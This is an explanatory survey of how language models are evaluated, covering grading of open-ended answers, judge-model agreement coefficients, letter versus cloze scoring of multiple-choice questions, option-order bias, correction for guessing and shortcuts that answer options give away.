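# Evaluating language models on open-ended tasks and on multiple-choice benchmarks

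## What has to be measured when an answer has no fixed label

Researchers, developers and buyers compare language models by running them on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for turning responses into a score. The rule is simple when a task is closed-ended, meaning that the possible answers are fixed in advance. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the model picks a letter and a program compares it with a key. But most of what people ask of language models is open-ended, meaning that the model writes its own answer and nobody could list every acceptable one beforehand. A person or a program then has to judge how good the answer is, and that judgment can be wrong.

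Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, call a benchmark "closed-form" if it can be scored against a known answer or by a deterministic procedure. They therefore count a programming task with automatic tests as closed-form, although it is open-ended under the definition above because an unlimited number of different programs can pass the same tests.

### Membership in a set of correct answers

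*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading formally. Let Q be a question, R a model's response, and A(Q) the set of texts that answer Q correctly, out of the infinitely many finite texts a model could produce. Grading R means deciding whether R ∈ A(Q). This is hard because A(Q) is usually far too large to write out and often has no short description that a program could check.

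How much trouble depends on the question. The fact that the prime numbers never run out can serve to show the range.

Suppose the question reads: "How many prime numbers are there? (A) exactly 25, (B) exactly 1,229, (C) exactly 78,498, (D) infinitely many." The only correct response is the letter D, so comparing two characters is enough to grade it. The options also change the task. The model receives the question together with the correct answer and several distractors (wrong options), and Chandak and colleagues point out that it now has to separate a right answer from wrong ones instead of producing one. Sometimes a reader can identify the right choice from the options alone, without seeing the question.

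Without answer options, "How many prime numbers are there?" still has one answer, but it can be worded in many ways, such as "infinitely many", "there is no largest one" or "the list never ends". The benchmark uses one of these as its reference answer, and a plain string comparison would reject the others. For numbers and formulas, a rule-based checker is often enough. This program extracts the final answer, the short result at the end of a solution, and tests by fixed rules whether it equals the reference, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. For ordinary prose, evaluators can use answer matching, in which a second language model checks whether the response means the same as the reference.

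Correct answers to "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" can differ in substance. Euclid multiplied together the primes on any finite list and added one. Euler worked from the fact that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A grader would learn little from comparing Euler's proof with a reference copy of Euclid's, and has to check the argument itself. A human expert can do that, as can a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output), and either may use a marking scheme that says how many points each part of the proof earns. A program that prints the first thousand primes also has countless correct versions, but the grader can run it and inspect the output. Checking an answer directly can be easier than matching it to a reference. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph containing a cycle. Finding the cycle takes little work, while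 deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling can take a great deal.

Finally, a model might be asked to explain to a twelve-year-old why anybody should care about all this. Two explanations can both be free of error, yet one can be much better than the other. Chandak and colleagues assume that every response is either true or false, but that assumption does not hold here because the question has no set of correct answers A(Q), only an ordering of responses from worse to better. The same is true of advice and essays. Graders can score such answers with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that often carry weights, or compare two answers and pick the better one.

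### Judging the grader

Validity and reliability matter in any score. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure, and reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. A score can easily be reliable without being valid. A program that graded explanations by counting words would return the same score every time, but that score would have almost nothing to do with quality. Chandak and colleagues make a similar but milder criticism of multiple choice, which they regard as a reliable measure of performance on multiple-choice tests but a poor measure of the ability to produce answers.

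For a grader that sorts answers into correct and incorrect, two rates describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Many papers report only how often the grader agrees with a human, and that figure can mislead badly. Suppose a human expert and a judge model grade the same 100 answers, with these results:

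| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Expert rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 84 of 100 answers. If the expert is always right, the judge accepts 82 of the 90 correct answers, a sensitivity of 91%, but rejects only 2 of the 10 wrong ones, a specificity of 20%. Overall agreement is still high because so few of the answers are wrong.

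An agreement coefficient corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, the coefficient is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Scott's π, which Chandak and colleagues use, calculates pₑ as if both graders accepted answers at random at their pooled rate. Here that rate is 0.9, so pₑ = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and π = (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the expert 90 times out of 100, more often than the judge in the table, but its π would be about −0.05. If the expert and the judge had each accepted half the answers and still agreed on 84, π would have been 0.68.

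The coefficients are also calculated differently, so a value means little unless the reader knows which coefficient it is. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own acceptance rate instead of the pooled rate, and weighted versions of kappa penalize small disagreements on a scale of marks less than large ones. The Brennan–Prediger kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, which gives 0.68 for the table above, compared with 0.11 for Scott's π.

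### Why tests came to use options

Multiple choice began as a way to make grading more reliable. Frederick J. Kelly, an American educationist, wrote his 1914 dissertation on the variability of teachers' marks. According to Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly complained that marking was too subjective and took up too much of a teacher's time. He proposed a test whose answers were either wholly right or wholly wrong. The state printing plant in Topeka issued his *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915), and his article in *The Journal of Educational Psychology* followed in February 1916. In one early item, the pupil sees a list of a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf, and has to draw a line around each animal that is useful on the farm. The instructions include the sentence "No other answer is right", and a pupil who underlines the cow gets no credit, so A(Q) is reduced to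 a single pencil mark.

Davidson writes that many educators objected to the test because it rewarded memory for detached facts, whereas an essay showed organisation and logic. According to Chandak and colleagues, Kelly himself later warned that such tests reduced learning to finding shortcuts. But the method suited large numbers of test-takers. Hack Education (2015) reports that the US military gave standardised tests to some 1.7 million men in 1917 and 1918, and that in 1937 IBM began selling a machine that read pencil marks and compared them with an answer key.

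Language-model researchers later made the same trade-off. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark known as MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers wanted to evaluate generated text, but they called generation "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and built a multiple-choice test because it was simple to score. Students gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, so some of the format came from tests written for people. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and the smaller ones scored about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

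### What benchmarks measured up to 2024

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which is how far a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. They used a keyword search, a screen by a language model and a manual check to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts coded those papers. The reviewers distinguished the phenomenon from the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short free answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

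Exact matching was the most common metric, appearing in 81.3% of the benchmarks and serving as the only metric in 40.7%. Judge models appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 40.0% of the benchmarks contained multiple-choice questions, while 46.4% asked for free responses and 38.5% for free responses of a few words. Much of the exact matching must therefore have been applied to text that the models wrote themselves, where a right answer in the wrong form can be marked wrong. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a small gap between two models was noise.

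About half the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding was also imperfect. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, the mean Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524, which would correspond to 76% raw agreement for a question with two possible codes. The broad pattern should hold despite this disagreement, but differences of a few percentage points may not.

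The choice of metric can affect whether a benchmark is a valid test of a skill. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are less sure that it tests "logical reasoning", because a model can reason correctly and still lose the mark through an arithmetic error. They suggest that the model could instead submit a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate.

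### What evaluators score in 2026

The review stopped at 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Evaluation practice has changed since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation that tests models, publishes a composite Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the method for version 5.0 (October 2026). None of the index's nine evaluations is multiple choice, and several test agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools.

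| Evaluation | Weight | Response | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Files from business tasks | Elo rating (computed from pairwise comparisons) on rubric-graded success, analysis and presentation |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Actions in business software | Objectives completed; zero for a guardrail violation |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Free-form answer about a long PDF | Judge model with a rubric; every criterion must pass |
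| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source code | Tests, and a rubric with a judge model; zero if a blocking check fails |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks in a computer terminal | Test suite, pass or fail |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Scientific tasks in a terminal | Test suite, pass or fail |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 10% | Python functions, formulas, numbers | Official grading server |
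| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Open answer | Accuracy (10%) and absence of hallucination (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Open answer | Language model checks equality with the reference |

Evaluations that use rubrics make up 35% of the index, and those scored only by test suites make up another 25%. The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal for responses of this kind. In its announcement of version 4.3, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA when partly finished tasks earned partial credit, but completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the tasks.

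Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, under "Legacy Evaluations" in its methodology. Version 4.0 of its index had already removed MMLU-Pro, as VentureBeat reported. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from the index on September 4, calling it "exceptional" and saturated, meaning leading models score too close to the top to be told apart. The complaint concerns the test's difficulty, not its multiple-choice format, and the organisation still runs MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with images, outside the index.

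*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether changing a benchmark's format changes what it measures. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which benchmarks ranked the models alike. If benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than a test of reasoning agrees with a test of something else. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response with a judge model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between judge-model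 scoring and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

These are correlations among existing benchmarks, which do not pair every concept with every format as an experiment would, so some of the format effect may come from the kinds of task that benchmark authors prefer to have judge models grade. However, a check on the data also suggests that format matters. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an older large-scale evaluation, on 14 shared benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the four that applied exact matching to free responses, probably because HELM showed the models worked examples of the expected output and Desai and colleagues did not.

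## How multiple-choice answers are scored

A program has to know which option the model chose before it can check that choice against the answer key. Evaluators determine the choice in one of three ways. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, compare the probabilities it assigns to the options' full texts, or let the model write an answer and extract the choice from it. These methods can give different choices for the same model on the same question.

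### One question, three procedures

An example question is "Where does most of the dry mass of a tree come from?", with the options (A) The soil, (B) Water, (C) Carbon dioxide in the air and (D) Sunlight. The correct answer is C. The table gives invented probabilities for one model.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Log-probability per character | Probability of the text, divided by its probability without the question |
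|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The soil | 0.41 | 0.02 | −0.49 | 400 |
| B. Water | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.70 | 30 |
| C. Carbon dioxide in the air | 0.36 | 0.0004 | −0.31 | 200 |
| D. Sunlight | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.58 | 50 |
| **Choice** | A | B | C | A |

For letter scoring, the prompt contains the question, the four labelled options and the word "Answer:". The language model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four option letters and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Here that is A, so the model gets the question wrong.

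Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator appends each option's text to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an option a with tokens a₁, a₂, …, the score is

ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so long options tend to score lower. Under raw cloze scoring, option B, "Water", scores higher than option C, "Carbon dioxide in the air", because it is 75 times as probable. Length normalisation divides each option's log probability by its length, here in characters. C then scores ln(0.0004)/25 = −0.31 and B scores ln(0.03)/5 = −0.70, so C has the higher score.

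*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two other units of length, tokens and bytes. Bytes have the advantage of not depending on how a particular model splits text into tokens. The paper also describes normalisation based on mutual information, which divides the option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "Answer:" alone. This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, gives the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "Bathtub" whatever the question. In the table, this last method selects the soil again.

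None of these normalisations is correct in general. OLMES chose one for each dataset partly by checking which most often gave 15 models their best score. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out a more basic problem with cloze scoring. A text can be probable because it is a good answer or because it is ordinary language, and the score mixes the two.

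In the third procedure, the model responds in its own words. Suppose option C is carbon dioxide and the model writes, "A common guess is the soil, but trees build wood from carbon in the air, so the answer is carbon dioxide." A human reader would record C. A program that takes the first capital letter standing alone would record A, because the response starts with the article "A". A program that looks for "the answer is" followed by an option letter would find nothing, and evaluators often count that as a wrong answer.

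### Base models and models that reason

Letter and cloze scoring suited base models, which have learned only to continue text. A base model may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, but it still assigns a probability to every option. Cloze scoring is the least demanding method because the model never has to connect an answer with a label.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested scoring setups on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters each and on three larger models. They preferred setups in which scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Cloze scoring worked better for the small models, while letter scoring became competitive for models with 7 billion parameters or more. For small models, they also preferred measuring the probability of the correct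 answer to measuring accuracy. Accuracy doesn't reflect a rise in that probability until the correct option overtakes the others.

Which model ranks highest can depend on the evaluation setup. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, and two setups ranked them in largely opposite orders (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.6). The setups differed in normalisation, averaging and metric, as well as in whether they used letters or cloze, so the comparison does not show which of these differences caused the reversal.

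Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared letter and cloze scoring more directly, using 22 models and eight benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with length-normalised cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with cloze. Lee and colleagues attribute this pattern to the wording of the tasks. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the options, whereas language models have learned to predict continuations. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps but often did not close them, even with ten.

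Neither kind of likelihood scoring fits a model that reasons before it answers. If r stands for the reasoning the model might write, its probability of finally choosing C is

P(C | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(C | x, r),

summed over every possible r. Letter scoring reads off the probability of C immediately after the prompt, when the reasoning is still empty. Nobody can compute the full sum, but an evaluator can estimate it by letting the model write several responses and counting the choices, which is the third procedure. *Global PIQA*, a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, published in 2025, accordingly keeps cloze scoring for base models and has instruction-tuned models write their answers.

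### Reading the choice out of a written answer

For a while, many evaluators also applied letter scoring to chat models. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the most probable first letter matched the option the model chose in its written answer. They tested six chat models on the MMLU questions and 414 survey questions about public issues, showing each question with its options in ten different orders. They sorted the written survey answers by option using a classifier that was right on 99% of test cases.

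On the survey questions, the first-token and written choices differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest model, Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, but in only 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, since a model that declines to give an opinion in writing still has a most probable letter. On MMLU, the small model's choices differed in 51.4% of cases, and its accuracy was 41.0% from the text but 34.9% from the first token. For Mixtral, the strongest model in the test, the mismatch was 9.0% and the accuracies were almost equal (66.3% and 65.9%). The figure of over 60% therefore comes from a weak model on sensitive questions and is weak evidence about models from 2026. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed.

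Extraction makes errors of its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, under four kinds of prompt. Four annotators then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option each one chose, or that it made no valid choice. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa 0.985). The automatic methods agreed with them as follows, again by Cohen's kappa:

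| Prompt | Pattern matching | First-token probability | xFinder, a model trained to extract answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Request to reason step by step | 0.84 | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Worked examples | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

All the methods worked well when the prompt forced a standard format, and worse when the models wrote freely. This affected whether step-by-step reasoning appeared to help on MMLU-Redux. With pattern matching, measured accuracy was 57.7% for the fixed format and 57.6% for step-by-step reasoning. With xFinder, it was 58.0% and 60.3%. Pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step responses, and in 11.3% of those to science and mathematics questions.

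xFinder was too willing to find an answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. (An examiner who marks only the final letter would not flag them either, so part of this is a difference in rules.) More worryingly, when a response endorsed no single option, xFinder sometimes solved the question itself and credited the model with the result. A larger extractor is not always an improvement, either. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, found that a rule-based matcher beat their fine-tuned classifiers on three sets of questionnaire answers. Extracting a formula or a number raises further problems, which belong with the grading of mathematics.

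### The order of the options

A model's answer can depend on the position of the correct option, although it should not. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, and it correctly chose option A, "heat". When Ok and colleagues rotated the options so that "heat" was at B, C and D, the model still chose A and was wrong all three times. An evaluation that used only the original order would have given it full credit for this question.

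Ok and colleagues used letter scoring to run 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks in every rotation of the answer options. On the benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points on average depending on which letter held the correct answer, and 15.4% of model pairs swapped rank between rotations.

They separate two things that a single measure of bias combines. The flip rate, F, is the share of questions on which the model's chosen content changes with the rotation. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. When a model sticks to the same content, its answers land once on each of the K letters over a full rotation, so these questions contribute an even share of 1/K to every letter. If g(r) is the share of answers at letter r among the flipping questions, the share among all questions is

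f(r) = (1 − F)/K + F · g(r), so that f(r) − 1/K = F · (g(r) − 1/K).

The standard deviation of the letter shares therefore equals the flip rate times the skew. A model that often changes its answer but favours A only slightly can have the same overall bias as one that rarely changes its answer but nearly always picks A when it does.

The distinction matters because the remedies work on different factors. One remedy estimates how much the model favours each letter regardless of content and divides that preference out. The best-known version, PriDe, reduced the 16.7-point range to 9.6 points, but just as many pairs of models changed places. Another remedy shows the options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the largest product. This reduced the range to 8.2 points and the share of pairs that changed places to 10.6%. Accuracy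 rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

A model's accuracy limits how often its answers can flip. Each flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so F cannot exceed K times the error rate. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them.

A stricter remedy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation. *MMBench* (2023) introduced this rule for models that read images. The evaluator can stop at the first mistake, so the test needs less than K times the computation of a single pass. The rule also nearly eliminates credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks the four letters independently with probabilities p₁ to p₄. Its chance of being right in all four rotations is p₁p₂p₃p₄,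 which is largest when every letter has probability 1/4. Guessing this way therefore scores at most (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 on average, or about 0.4%, compared with 25% for a single pass. A model that always answers A scores zero. *WOVEN* (2026) reports that a base model scored exactly 0.4% on one spatial reasoning test.

The rule heavily penalizes models with some knowledge. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering correctly in each rotation would get only 66% of the questions right. For that reason, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) averages over the rotations instead. A single pass may be enough if only the ranking matters, because *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found broadly the same ranking with and without the strict rule. This is compatible with the reversals that Ok and colleagues counted, since closely matched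 models can change places without altering the broad order.

Rotating the answer options doesn't correct for the effects of other prompt details. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) controlled for option order and varied only the labels (such as A or 1), the punctuation after them and the separators between options. This produced 48 formats with the same meaning. On one benchmark, changing the format moved a model from second-lowest to first of seven and raised its score by nearly 50 percentage points. One cause was that some models read "(A" as a single token, so the prompt never contained the separate token "A" that they had to output.

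### Correcting for guessing

A score of 25% on four-option questions may reflect no knowledge at all. The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k,

and solving for s gives

s = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1).

With four options, correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 70% to (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 60%. With ten options, the same accuracy falls only to about 67%, because a guess is less likely to be right. The largest GPT-3 model's 43.9% on MMLU becomes 25%. The correction doesn't change how models rank on a single benchmark with a fixed number of options, but it matters when evaluators average over benchmarks with different numbers of options. Qian and colleagues include a version of the correction that sets scores below chance to zero.

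The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly is crude. A model that could always rule out two of four options, but never decide between the other two, would be 50% accurate and have a corrected score of 33%, although it never knew an answer. Teachers can apply the same formula when marking a test by subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends that benchmark designers borrow scoring methods from education that discourage guessing.

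### Why a benchmark might keep multiple choice

Despite these problems, multiple choice has practical advantages. Once the model's choice is known, grading is exact and repeatable, and it takes almost no computation. It needs no judge model, so scores do not change when a company updates or withdraws one. Most of the problems above also have known remedies, such as fixing the answer format and rotating the order of the options.

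Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested free-form answers before choosing the answer format for *PRISMM-Bench*, a benchmark of 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers noticed in 353 scientific papers. One example is error bars that extend below zero for a quantity that cannot be negative. In the main task, a model sees the relevant parts of a paper and picks the correct description of the inconsistency from four options. For comparison, eight models described the inconsistency in their own words on a subset of the questions. Three judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM 4.5V, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each description matched the known inconsistency.

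The paper gives three reasons for keeping multiple choice, all of them problems with using language models as judges. First, the judges disagreed about the same answers. With the paper excerpts in view, GPT-5 gave one small model an average of 1.66 and ranked it last of eight, while GLM 4.5V gave it 2.78 and ranked it fifth. Second, repeated grading could give different results, because GPT-5 did not allow the setting that removes randomness from its output. Third, the judges tended to favour models from their own family.

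The evidence for these reasons is uneven. With the excerpts, Gemini and GPT-5 each ranked itself first, but without them Gemini ranked GPT-5 first. The two judges also ordered 24 of the 28 pairs of models the same way when they had the excerpts, so they disagreed mostly about the level of the scores and a few close pairs. Most importantly, Selch and colleagues compared the formats' reliability but did not check the judges against human graders, so they could not tell which format better measured the ability to find inconsistencies. Their multiple-choice questions had to be revised to measure that ability better, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered 57.6% of an early version correctly without seeing any part of the papers.

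## What answer options give away

The early version of Selch and colleagues' questions contained option shortcuts, which are ways to find the right option from the options themselves without being able to produce the answer. Some shortcuts come from careless wording, but well-written options can contain them too.

Suppose a model has to find the number x that satisfies x³ + x = 130. Without options, it has to solve the equation. With the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, it can try each number until one fits (5³ + 5 = 130). A model that makes a small mistake and arrives at 5.2 can still pick 5 as the nearest option. A model that only notices that 3 and 4 are too small can guess between the other two and be right half the time. All of this takes some mathematics, so the model deserves some credit, but a correct choice doesn't show that it could have found the answer without the options.

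### Answering without the question

The most direct test for shortcuts is to hide the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to pick the right option from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise on half of the test questions, keeping the other half for testing. The last column below shows the results after the standard correction for guessing.

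| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (images also hidden) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these benchmarks were attempts to fix the problem. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, went from four options to two after Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Models do worse on it than on the original when they are only given the options in a prompt, but the trained classifier did better. Options written by language models may make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro went from four options to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo,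 and its right answers are easier to tell from the wrong ones than MMLU's.

These figures show that right and wrong options differ systematically in their wording. They are lower bounds, because a better classifier might find more differences. But they don't show that the models people evaluate use these differences. The classifier was trained to recognize patterns in each benchmark, and the same model without that training scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may ignore a shortcut when it can see the question. If a model already knows the answer, the shortcut doesn't raise its score.

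Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a similar test in August 2026 without training the models for it. The test used 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission had published for candidates for appeal courts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw only the options, in eight random orders, and was right 38.3% of the time. It answered 1,419 questions correctly in all eight orders, whereas random guessing would be expected to do so on about 0.2 questions.

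Deleting the questions that one model can answer blind may leave many that another model can. Ovcharov removed those that Haiku got right blind at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining questions, below chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%.

A blind score above chance can also come from a habit of picking one position. If a model picks position j in a share qⱼ of its answers, and the correct option is there in a share gⱼ of the questions, then habit alone earns it

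q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + q₃g₃ + q₄g₄.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% blind, but it answered A 92% of the time and A was correct in 29% of the questions, so its letter preference alone would score 28.7%. Four of the eighteen models other than Haiku scored well above what their letter preferences would produce: GPT-5.6 (by 26.5 points), Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0), GPT-5.4 (10.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.1). The others were within about 3 points of that baseline.

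The strong models may be recognising phrases from the civil code. One question in the set asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the code. Recognising it takes legal knowledge, but not the same kind as knowing which rule answers a given question. Memorisation seems a less likely explanation, although the questions had been public since July 2024. To test for it, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it word for word. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close on 8.6% of the questions tested, but it was no better at answering those questions blind than the other questions. The samples were small, so some effect of memory remains possible.

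GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered set when it could see the question. It may have reached most of those answers from the question itself, but the evidence above does not establish how it reached them.

Rewriting the options worked no better than filtering. When Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's blind accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is below chance, so a model could do better by avoiding the options that look right. The only options that gave no useful clues were in a set of four-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams. Those options just refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

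Options can also reveal what the question is. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models the options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing question. The best model recovered what the question was testing in 26.8% of cases, as scored by a judge model. Another language model then reviewed 120 of the accepted reconstructions twice. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the options and standard textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail that the model could only have remembered. A model that can work out the question from the options can then try to answer it, so it can score above chance without seeing the question even if the options' wording has no flaws.

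### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Researchers can hide the question to measure how much the options reveal about the answer. Measuring how much the options raise an ordinary score requires keeping the question and removing the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) did this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, and also varied when the options appeared.

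| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Free answer | Sees the question, reasons and writes an answer |
| Standard multiple choice | Sees the question and options, reasons and picks one |
| Options only | Sees the options, reasons and picks one |
| Reasoning first | Reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and immediately gives a letter |
| None of the above | Works with a set in which "No other option is correct" has replaced one option |

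To compare the first two conditions, Raman and colleagues have to allow for lucky guesses. Let A_FT be a model's accuracy with free answers, A_MC its accuracy with multiple choice and k the number of options. They define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

As in the correction for guessing, suppose a model solves the questions it can and guesses the rest. It would then score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k on multiple choice, and E is the amount by which its actual score exceeds this. For example, if a model scores 90% on four-option questions and 60% on free answers, then E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. Solving and guessing would have given it 70%, and the options added another 20 points in some other way.

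Raman and colleagues report that models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. They report a larger gap for reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Some models gained less, such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 77.3% with free answers and so could have gained at most 22.7 points. Still, nearly every model did better with options than expected if it had solved the questions it could and guessed on the rest.

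Models sometimes reached a wrong result and then picked the option nearest to it, but this explained only part of the gain from having options. It happened in about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some small models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

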